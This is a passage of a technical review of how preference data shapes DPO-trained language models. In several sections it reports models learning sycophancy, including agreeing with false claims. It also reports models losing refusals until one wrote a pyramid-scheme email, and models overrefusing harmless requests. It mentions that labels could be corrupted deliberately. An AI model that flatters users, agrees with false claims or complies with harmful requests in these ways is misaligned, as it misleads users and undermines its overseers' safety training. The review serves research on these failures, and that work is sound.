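| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500 pairs. 100 pairs or fewer were enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists.

The added pairs made the formatting bias unusually easy to learn. The two answers in each pair differed only in formatting, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them, and no other pair in the data showed a plain answer beating a formatted one. In an ordinary dataset, formatted answers also lose many comparisons, and a few hundred biased pairs would have to outweigh those losses. The result is therefore better evidence about features rare in a dataset than about common ones. It should carry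 over to DPO, but the researchers did not run DPO directly on the added pairs.

Deleting the formatted answers removed 57% of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate on RewardBench. Training a reward model to give separate scores for quality and formatting, with a penalty for quality scores that tracked formatting, worked better. It brought preferences for bold text and lists close to 50% with little loss of accuracy.

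### DPO with a biased reward model

The next experiments used these reward models to label the training data for DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. The top-ranked answer was used as the chosen answer and the bottom-ranked as the rejected one. The researchers then trained Llama on these pairs for two epochs at a beta of 0.1.

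Llama already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO increased both with all four reward models that Zhang and colleagues tried. Bold text increased more when the reward model had been trained on added bold pairs. But both features became more common even with the reward model trained without added pairs, which had shown almost no preference for or against lists in the removal test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples doesn't fully remove the bias. It is also possible that the answers with lists were more complete, so the reward model ranked them higher for their content, and DPO then taught Llama to write more lists.

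Training in repeated rounds had a stronger effect. This time the researchers started from a Llama model that had only had supervised fine-tuning and used less formatting in its answers. The reward model's training data included 0.7% added bold pairs and 1.4% added list pairs, or about 2% biased pairs in total. They trained one version of the language model on 60,000 prompts at once and another in three rounds of 20,000, with the model writing new answers for each round.

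After one round, the second model used about as much formatting as the model trained on all 60,000 prompts, and after later rounds it used much more. Training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, also produced more formatting than a single DPO run. The researchers explain that a model that keeps writing new answers can exploit the reward model's preferences more efficiently.

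That is probably part of the reason, but the researchers also replaced the reference model after each round. In the list example, three rounds of this with the same 55% preference would multiply the odds of a list by about 410 instead of 7.4, raising lists from 20% of answers to 99%. A fairer test of fresh answers would keep the original reference model throughout.

Ferrara and colleagues' results for Markdown showed that formatting doesn't always spread under DPO. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues paired the best and worst of the model's own answers, so every pair contained answers the model was already likely to write. MultiPref is a fixed dataset, and its pairs may be less relevant to the choices a particular model makes.

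### Jargon, vagueness and lists

Formatting is easy to remove from an answer, but jargon and vagueness are harder to remove because they run through the whole text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary these too. They studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

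To isolate a feature such as jargon, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites instead of using the original, so any side effect of rewriting, such as a smoother style, should be present in both. For a question about exercise, a plain answer might mention healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis".

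Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared the majority verdicts with the choices of four reward models and three judging models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, and preferred both far more often than people did. Reward models and people both had a very strong preference for lists, and disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

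The reward models preferred the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. Similar overall rates can therefore come from different choices on individual pairs. The models used as judges chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so DPO datasets labelled by such models may favour flattery more than those labelled by people.

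Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. People could call a pair a tie, but the models had to choose. The formula treats a tie as if people had not preferred the exaggerated version, so a model that chose that version was counted as wrong even if both were equally good.

The four reward models had all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and the researchers looked for the same features in 2,500 of its pairs. When only one of the two answers used a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. By the arithmetic above, even that small preference could multiply the odds of jargon by almost six in a DPO model trained with a beta of 0.1. But 54.4% is close enough to 50% that chance could account for part of the difference. If 500 of the pairs differed in jargon, the standard error would be more than two percentage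 points.

The reward models' preference for vague answers is harder to trace to the data. Vagueness had about the same correlation with the labels in the Skywork pairs as with people's choices between the altered answers, yet the reward models favored vague answers much more than those people did. Perhaps vague answers share some other feature with chosen answers, such as touching on more aspects of a question.

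The researchers then tried to repair the reward models by fine-tuning them on new pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. After fine-tuning, the models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while their RewardBench scores barely changed.

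The same treatment increased disagreement between the reward models and people on two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the treatment, the models had preferred lists about as often as people did and flattery slightly less often, so pairs that always penalized these features made the models prefer them too rarely. Developers should therefore check whether a model prefers a feature more or less often than people do before adding corrective pairs.

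DPO could train on such pairs without changing the loss, but Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test this. The pairs might help less in DPO than in a reward model, because lowering the probability of an answer that GPT-4o wrote may do little to stop the trained model from writing vague sentences of its own.

### Evidence that people prefer agreement

Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, is a more serious problem than overusing lists. A sycophantic model agrees with users or validates them when the facts or the situation call for a different response.

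In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being in an interpersonal conflict where most people would think they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, or about half a point to one point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the affirming chatbot more, although talking to it made them less willing to apologise or repair the relationship.

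These experiments are good evidence that affirmation can raise a user's rating of an answer, but they aren't direct evidence about preference pairs. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, whereas an annotator compares two and might notice that one is flattering. The replies that didn't affirm the user also disapproved outright, so the experiments don't show how an affirming reply would compare with a tactful, balanced one.

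In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade answers from three preference datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the last of which has annotators from five countries. The model placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of what the user had claimed. When tested against human judgments, its grades agreed about 92% of the time.

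| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer's win rate, without ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The researchers call the preference for agreement weak, because the first column exceeds the third by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. But DPO can turn a weak preference into a large change in the model's behavior. If agreement worked like the single feature in the list example, training at a beta of 0.1 on the win rates in the last column would multiply the odds of agreement by about 35 for the first two datasets and by 2.7 for the third. These figures are only illustrations, since agreement comes in degrees and agreeable answers may also be more helpful in other ways.

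Agreeing with the user is often right, so the researchers also sorted the pairs by whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the gap in favour of agreement was 15.1 points for valid claims about the user's own actions or work, but only 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Chatbot Arena was an exception, with a gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral claims and 11.5 for valid claims about the user's actions. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred responses that agreed less with invalid moral claims. Some of these groups may contain little more than 100 pairs, so individual figures could be off by several points.

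Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding appropriate agreement can also teach a model to agree with false claims. Suppose 90 of every 100 pairs concern a true claim, and annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The other ten concern a false claim, and annotators prefer the correction 60% of the time. Agreement then wins 58% of all comparisons. A model that can't tell true claims from false ones will learn to agree with both, even though annotators favored correcting the false ones. A model that can tell them apart could reach a lower loss by learning to agree with true claims and correct false ones, but it has far fewer examples of false claims to learn from.

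### Flattery from a judge's instructions

A language model's scores can also favour agreement because of how developers word the grading instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning flattery. One set of criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

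They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, using judges that followed these criteria. For each of 20 values, one judge emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average when the judge emphasised the value, and in 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. The first rate was higher for all 20 values, and the gap grew steadily during training.

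The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to encourage flattery. Twenty randomly chosen values had mixed effects, so the experiment shows that a judge's criteria can cause the problem but not how often they do. DPO should be vulnerable to the same problem when its preference labels come from a judge with such instructions, although the effect may not be the same size as under GRPO.

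### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimising a reward makes flattery more common. Consider a prompt that contains a false claim. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the claim, and assume that the rest correct it. Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers and M₀ the same average over the correcting ones, where r is the reward. In the ideal solution:

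change in the share that agrees = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / (pM₁ + (1 − p)M₀)

The formula here uses DPO's beta, whereas the paper defines beta the other way round, so that a larger value allows more drift. If agreeing with the claim adds 0.20 to an answer's reward and beta is 0.1, the share of answers that agree rises from 20% (p) to 65%, as in the list example. If the reference model never agrees with the claim, p is zero and stays there. This partly protects models that already give the correct answer with high probability.

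When beta is large, training moves the model towards whichever type of answer, agreeing or correcting, has the higher average reward. When beta is small, a few extreme rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 0, while 99% of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.1 and the other 1% have +1. Correcting answers then have the higher average reward. At a beta of 1, M₁ is 0.92 and M₀ is 1, so training reduces agreement. At a beta of 0.1, M₁ is about 220, and the model moves almost entirely towards the few agreeing answers with high rewards.

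The researchers then related the average reward to the preference labels. For every comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they converted the agreeing answer's probability of being preferred into log-odds, and they averaged the results. If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, a positive average means that the reward favours agreement.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when this average is negative. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine out of ten pairs but only 1% in the tenth. It wins 54% overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative. A reward model that can score every answer separately would favour correction on average, but one that learned only a single bonus or penalty for agreement would fit the 54% and favour agreement. The theorem assumes the first kind of model, so it may be too optimistic about models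 that rely on simple features.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common, and sampling more answers increased the effect. On the other questions, the same procedure reduced agreement. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned model it was compared with.

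DPO is designed to reach the same ideal solution, so the formula applies to it, using the reward that best fits its preference labels. The experiments tested reward models, selection among samples and one PPO model, so their results don't apply to DPO. A DPO run could also end far from the ideal solution on prompts that its preference pairs don't cover.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery is worst when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the prompt's mistake. Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own messages, and the large gap on invalid moral claims in that dataset fits this idea. The support is weak, because the three datasets also differ in their topics, annotators and answers.

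The paper also derives the smallest reward penalty that would stop training from increasing the model's agreement with false claims. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the researchers haven't tested the penalty in training.

### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of flattery in a released model is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished rolling out in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

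In an early assessment, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

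Other changes affected how the model used memory, and OpenAI says memory can make flattery worse in some cases. Tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues support this. Placing a matching description of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models, without further training.

OpenAI's account describes reinforcement learning and does not mention DPO, so the episode can't be counted as a DPO failure. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer rather than comparing two. OpenAI hasn't published a test of each change on its own, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

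Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. If a developer built preference pairs from such ratings and then judged the DPO model by the same kind of rating, flattery would count as an improvement in both training and evaluation.

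## How preference data can make a model less safe

Preference pairs can also make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests. This can happen when random errors flip the preference labels in safety data, when annotators dislike refusals, or when both answers in a pair are harmful. It can even happen when every label is correct but the two answers are too similar.

### Swapped marks in safety data

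*CompassDPO* used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which answer is more helpful and which is safer. The researchers randomly swapped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the safety labels in about 27,000 pairs, then used those labels to train Pythia 2.8B with plain DPO.

They then gave each trained model 798 test prompts and had two safety classifiers, MD-Judge and Nemotron Safety Guard, label each answer as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of answers a classifier labelled unsafe. They also had GPT-4.1 mini decide whether the model's answer or the dataset's chosen answer was safer.

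| Training | Unsafe, MD-Judge | Unsafe, Nemotron | Win rate on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 73.3% | 26.9% | 40.2% |
| DPO, no added swaps | 57.1% | 19.2% | 44.2% |
| DPO, 10% swapped | 60.8% | 17.4% | 45.1% |
| DPO, 20% swapped | 66.3% | 23.9% | 43.2% |
| DPO, 30% swapped | 69.1% | 25.2% | 41.8% |

With no added swaps, DPO lowered the rate of unsafe answers by 16 percentage points according to MD-Judge and by 8 according to Nemotron. Swapping 30% of the preference labels removed about three-quarters of both reductions, leaving the model only slightly safer than the pretrained one.

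The effect of 10% swaps is unclear. One classifier flagged more unsafe answers and the other flagged fewer, and with 798 prompts both changes could be due to chance. The two classifiers' rates of unsafe answers also differ widely, so the trend is more informative than any single rate.

The researchers tested swaps only on Pythia, which learned little from the safety data even without swaps. The same training without swaps reduced Llama-3.2-3B's unsafe answers from 66.8% to 11.3%, according to MD-Judge. Im and Li's results on well-separated data suggest that a model that separates safe from unsafe answers this well might tolerate more swaps.

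A model with a low attack success rate may still refuse requests it should answer. All the tested versions of Llama-3.2-3B trained with DPO and related methods often refused harmless requests that looked dangerous.

Someone could also corrupt marks deliberately, and carefully chosen changes might do more damage than the same number of random ones.

### Annotators who dislike refusals

Randomly swapped preference labels weaken safety training, but labels that consistently favor compliance train a model to be less safe. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets for consistent preferences without specifying them in advance.

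The researchers first turned each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and subtracted one answer's vector from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a vector down into a few recurring features, to represent each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

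On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusal had the largest effect of any feature, lowering an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. Avoiding sexual descriptions lowered it by 14 points. The researchers read the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. The preference was reversed in HH-RLHF, where going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. A developer who merges the two datasets therefore trains on conflicting preference labels.

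*EvalTree* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Chatbot Arena votes. In pairs where OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only one answer as toxic, users preferred the toxic answer 50.9% of the time and the non-toxic one 28.0%. The rest were ties.

Excluding ties, the toxic answer won about 64% of these votes. By the last section's arithmetic for a single feature, DPO at a beta of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a toxic answer by about 390. A model that gave toxic answers to 0.1% of toxic requests before training would give them to 28% afterwards. Strongly biased preference labels could therefore make a rare behaviour common, though a real training run would probably stop well short of this increase.

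Movva and colleagues swapped the preference labels in up to 1,000 Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature to see whether this would improve safety. They trained separate 3-billion-parameter reward models on the original data and on each altered version, then tested them on RewardBench 2, where random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Swapping 1,000 pairs raised accuracy on the safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant change on the rest of the test.

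The original score of 8.9% is far worse than guessing, so the reward model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. A DPO model trained on the same data should learn to prefer them too, but the researchers didn't train one to measure how strong the effect would be. They cite earlier work by Ivison and colleagues, who found that preference training on Arena data harmed safety.

These votes also affect evaluation, because Arena uses them to rank chatbots. After the researchers changed the anti-refusal votes, the ratings of 16 of the 30 models shifted by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who trains on the original votes and then checks the model against the Arena ranking may therefore mistake a loss of safety for an improvement.

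### Traits in ordinary-looking pairs

Pairs that have nothing to do with dangerous requests can also teach a model undesirable traits. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting a question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points, while giving direct advice without asking a clarifying question raised it by 7. These preferences may be reasonable for simple questions, but a model could learn from them to sound certain in general, including on medical questions where it should hesitate. Movva and colleagues connect this preference to earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

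Their example from Community Alignment shows how a preference can spread beyond its original context. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading the pairs, the researchers concluded that the annotators disliked these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A model trained on these choices might learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant.

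The researchers didn't test whether training on these pairs produces the trait, so this example only suggests what a model could learn. Such a test would train models with and without the pairs, then compare their answers to questions where the trait is inappropriate.

### When both answers are harmful

Yeh and colleagues point out that annotators who must choose between two harmful answers may pick at random. Even a careful choice shows only that one answer is less harmful than the other.

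Suppose a model refuses an unsafe request 80% of the time and gives each of two harmful answers 10% of the time. An annotator compares the two harmful answers and correctly marks the vaguer one as safer than the detailed one. At a beta of 0.1, DPO can reach a margin of 0.22 by making the vague answer nine times as likely as the detailed one. Their probabilities could then be 9% and 1%, with refusals rising to 90%, or 45% and 5%, with refusals falling to 50%. The loss is the same in both cases because the pair doesn't include a refusal.

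*CompassDPO* provides indirect evidence that a chosen answer in PKU-SafeRLHF can be a poor example of safe behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models on the chosen answers alone and compared them with models trained by DPO on the full pairs. The table gives the share of answers that MD-Judge classed as unsafe.

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on chosen answers | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
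| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 68.7% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 69.9% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.2% | 70.6% | 20.6% |

Fine-tuning Qwen to imitate the chosen answers made it much less safe. One likely reason is that many of these answers were unsafe, though less so than the rejected ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini judged the chosen answers safer than the fine-tuned model's own answers about 75% of the time.

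Training on the same pairs with DPO made all three models safer, so learning from the difference between two answers can work even when the better one is a poor example. But the dataset also contains pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and these may account for most of the improvement.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO only on pairs in which neither answer refused an unsafe request. Both models refused less often afterwards. The probability of the chosen answers also fell, so some of the probability lost by refusals must have moved to harmful answers outside the pairs.

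### How correct marks can reduce refusals

Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers both the DPO loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. The displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

For example, suppose a model can answer "No", "Never" or "Yes", and should prefer "No" to "Never". Before DPO, it answers "No" 60% of the time, "Never" 35% and "Yes" 5%. Training can change only one internal number, which measures how agreeable the answer should be. Raising this number by 1 adds 1 to the score for "Yes", and subtracts 1 from the score for "No" and 2 from the score for "Never". The model exponentiates the scores and rescales them to get probabilities.

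| Increase in the internal number | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | Loss at a beta of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 54.6% | 11.7% | 33.6% | 0.644 |
| 2 | 17.8% | 1.4% | 80.8% | 0.598 |

"No" is more agreeable than "Never", so a higher number widens the gap between them and lowers the loss. But "Yes" is even more agreeable, so it gains the most.

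Real models represent each word with a vector of many numbers, and the same principle applies. Let w⁺, w⁻ and w_z be the output vectors of the chosen token, the rejected token and some other token z. Training on one pair of single-token answers changes the log-probability of z at a rate that depends on:

w_z · (w⁺ − w⁻)

The tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors point in the same direction as the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If those two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes much of their shared meaning, and the result may point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

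Razin and colleagues tested this by training models with DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" at one point fell from 85% to 1%. In the first five steps, the probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 40 percentage points. But by step 25, nearly all the gain had gone to other spellings of "no", such as the lower-case form, so the reversal in meaning was temporary. In Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, words with a different meaning gained probability in only a few runs, also mostly in the first steps.

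The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that displacement can happen than that it usually reverses the meaning of a model's answers. It also shows that some proposed causes are not necessary, because displacement occurred with only one preference pair, with one-word answers and in models that had not been fine-tuned before DPO.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues found a more worrying result with full-length answers to unsafe requests. They took about 370 training prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were going to train. They marked refusals as better than compliance and used a reward model to choose when both answers refused or both complied. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

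After one epoch of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. In one example, Llama originally wrote two nearly identical refusals to a request for an email promoting a pyramid scheme to retired women, but it wrote the email after DPO.

These are large effects in DPO-trained models, and they occurred even though the refusal was marked as better in every pair with one refusal and one compliant answer. The pairs also didn't favor helpfulness over safety. However, the training settings may have made the drop larger than usual. The researchers chose the highest learning rate that still reduced the loss, ten times the rate in the *CompassDPO* experiments. A lower rate might move less probability away from refusals.

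Further tests suggest that the similarity of the answers was the main problem. The researchers measured similarity with a score called CHES, which uses the model's internal vectors. H⁺ is the sum of these vectors over all the positions in the chosen answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected one:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score is high when the vectors of the rejected answer overlap strongly with those of the chosen one. On UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the probability of chosen answers most in the groups of pairs with the highest scores and raised it in the groups with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

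CHES also depends on length, because a longer answer adds more vectors to its sum. Scores tend to be high when the rejected answer is longer and low when the chosen answer is longer. DPO may therefore raise the probability of a chosen answer more easily when it is the longer one, which could add to the model's verbosity.

For the safety data, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, about 18 pairs. Training on these raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but when more pairs were kept, refusals fell again. Training on pairs in which humans had labelled one answer a refusal and the other compliant, with answers written by a range of models, also avoided the problem.

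Likelihood displacement still occurred with the filtered pairs. The average log-probability of the chosen answers fell by about 46 for Gemma and 28 for Llama, compared with 59 and 48 on the full data. Refusals rose anyway, presumably because the lost probability went to other refusals. A drop in the chosen answer's probability therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has become less safe, and developers need to check what the model writes in place of that answer.

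### What later work adds

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains why the loss does little to prevent displacement. The margin grows without limit as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, even if the chosen answer's probability also falls.

According to the analysis in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO training step raises an answer's probability if the answer's true chance of winning is higher than the chance the model currently gives it. An answer that never appears in the data gets no update. But real models use the same parameters for many answers, so an update meant for two refusals can still change how likely the model is to comply.

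*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises another explanation, the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of rejected answers shifts probability from nearly all answers to the one the model is already most confident in. This could make a model repetitive without making it unsafe. It doesn't readily explain why models that refused three-quarters of requests became more likely to comply, so the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected answers probably matters too.

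Researchers still regard displacement as an open problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for versions of the loss that prevent it. But Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, because DPO has improved many models at that task. A slightly different recipe can be as good as the chosen one, but the alternative to a refusal may be a harmful answer.

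### Safety pairs written by several models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that taking the chosen answers from a stronger model, a possible solution to the problem of similar refusals, can also make safety training less effective. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on answers to the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the answers came from. They tested the models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harmfulness score.

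The safest models were trained only on their own answers, with a reward model choosing the best and worst. Models trained on the best and worst answers from a pool of several models were less safe. The least safe models were trained on pairs that always compared one of their own answers with one from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original dataset.

When the researchers did the same with general prompts, average scores on five standard benchmarks hardly changed. A developer who checked only those benchmarks could therefore choose the wrong data for safety training.

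The researchers suggest that the models learned to recognise which model had written an answer instead of what made it safe. A linear classifier could easily separate GPT-4o's answers from the trained model's own, and the DPO loss on these pairs fell almost to zero within a few steps. At a loss of 0.01, a pair has only about a fiftieth of its initial gradient weight. If the model reaches that point by copying GPT-4o's style, it can learn very little about safety from the remaining pairs.

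Across models and datasets, attacks generally succeeded more often when the pairs were easier to separate. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the datasets also differed in the quality and content of their answers. Each attack success rate came from only 100 responses, so small differences between individual models could be due to chance.

These results seem to conflict with those of Razin and colleagues, whose models became less safe after training on their own answers. The starting models may explain the difference. A model that already refuses most requests will often produce two refusals, whereas a less cautious model is more likely to produce one safe and one unsafe answer for the reward model to tell apart. Neither experiment tested this directly, but together they suggest that one answer in a safety pair should clearly comply and the other clearly refuse, with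 as little difference in style as possible.

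## Correcting the loss or cleaning the data

A developer who suspects that a dataset contains wrong labels can change the loss so that each label has less influence on the model, or clean the data by finding doubtful pairs and either discarding them or flipping their labels. Most methods of both kinds are designed for labels flipped at random. When the errors depend systematically on something such as answer length, some of these methods do worse than plain DPO.

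### Building a flip rate into the loss

The DPO loss for a pair with margin m is ℓ(m) = −log σ(m). Swapping the chosen and rejected answers changes the sign of the margin, so the loss for the opposite label is ℓ(−m). Two corrections combine ℓ(m) and ℓ(−m), and both require knowing the flip rate ε in advance.

Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO), also called label smoothing, adds them:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m)

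*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* shows that this changes a pair's gradient weight from 1 − σ(m) to 1 − ε − σ(m). At a flip rate of 20%, the weight reaches zero when σ(m) is 0.8, which is a margin of ln 4, or 1.39. Beyond that point the loss pulls the margin back down. A pair with one fixed mark therefore has a finite best margin, which it doesn't have under plain DPO. This limit still allows a large change, since at a beta of 0.1 a margin of 1.39 multiplies the odds of the marked answer by about a million.

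The unbiased correction, rDPO, comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan. It subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

rDPO loss = ( (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m) ) / (1 − 2ε)

At a flip rate of 20%, the observed label gets a weight of 1.33 and the reversed label gets −0.33. Let m be the margin in favour of the truly better answer. Correct labels contribute 0.8 × (1.33 ℓ(m) − 0.33 ℓ(−m)) to the average loss, and swapped labels contribute 0.2 × (1.33 ℓ(−m) − 0.33 ℓ(m)). The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, which leaves ℓ(m), the loss on clean labels.

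The table gives the best margins when many people mark each pair and 20% of the marks are swapped.

| True preference | DPO, clean marks | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 4.60 |

So cDPO doesn't undo the swaps. They have already shrunk the margin, and cDPO shrinks it again.

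The rDPO loss is right on average, but it varies more from one sample of marks to another than the plain DPO loss does. Under plain DPO, the losses for a correct and a swapped mark on the same pair differ by m. Under rDPO they differ by m / (1 − 2ε), which is 1.67 times as much at a flip rate of 20% and five times as much at 40%.

A less obvious problem arises when each pair has only one mark. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes a pair towards its mark, again at a flip rate of 20%.

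| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| +2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| +4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

The rDPO weight is always DPO's weight plus 0.33. Opposing labels on similar pairs are supposed to cancel this constant addition, but nothing cancels it if the model has memorised a pair. rDPO then keeps widening the margin after plain DPO has almost stopped, which trains the model further in the wrong direction if the pair is swapped.

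The last column comes from a loss that the statistician J. B. Copas described in 1988, −log( (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m) ). This is the exact negative log-likelihood of a mark when the flip rate ε is known. If the model ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one, the pair has almost no effect on training, because the mark is more likely to be a swap than a real preference. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, where the true preferences were known, the average estimation error under random swaps was 0.63 with plain DPO, 0.41 with rDPO and 0.385 with this loss. cDPO was slightly worse than plain DPO.

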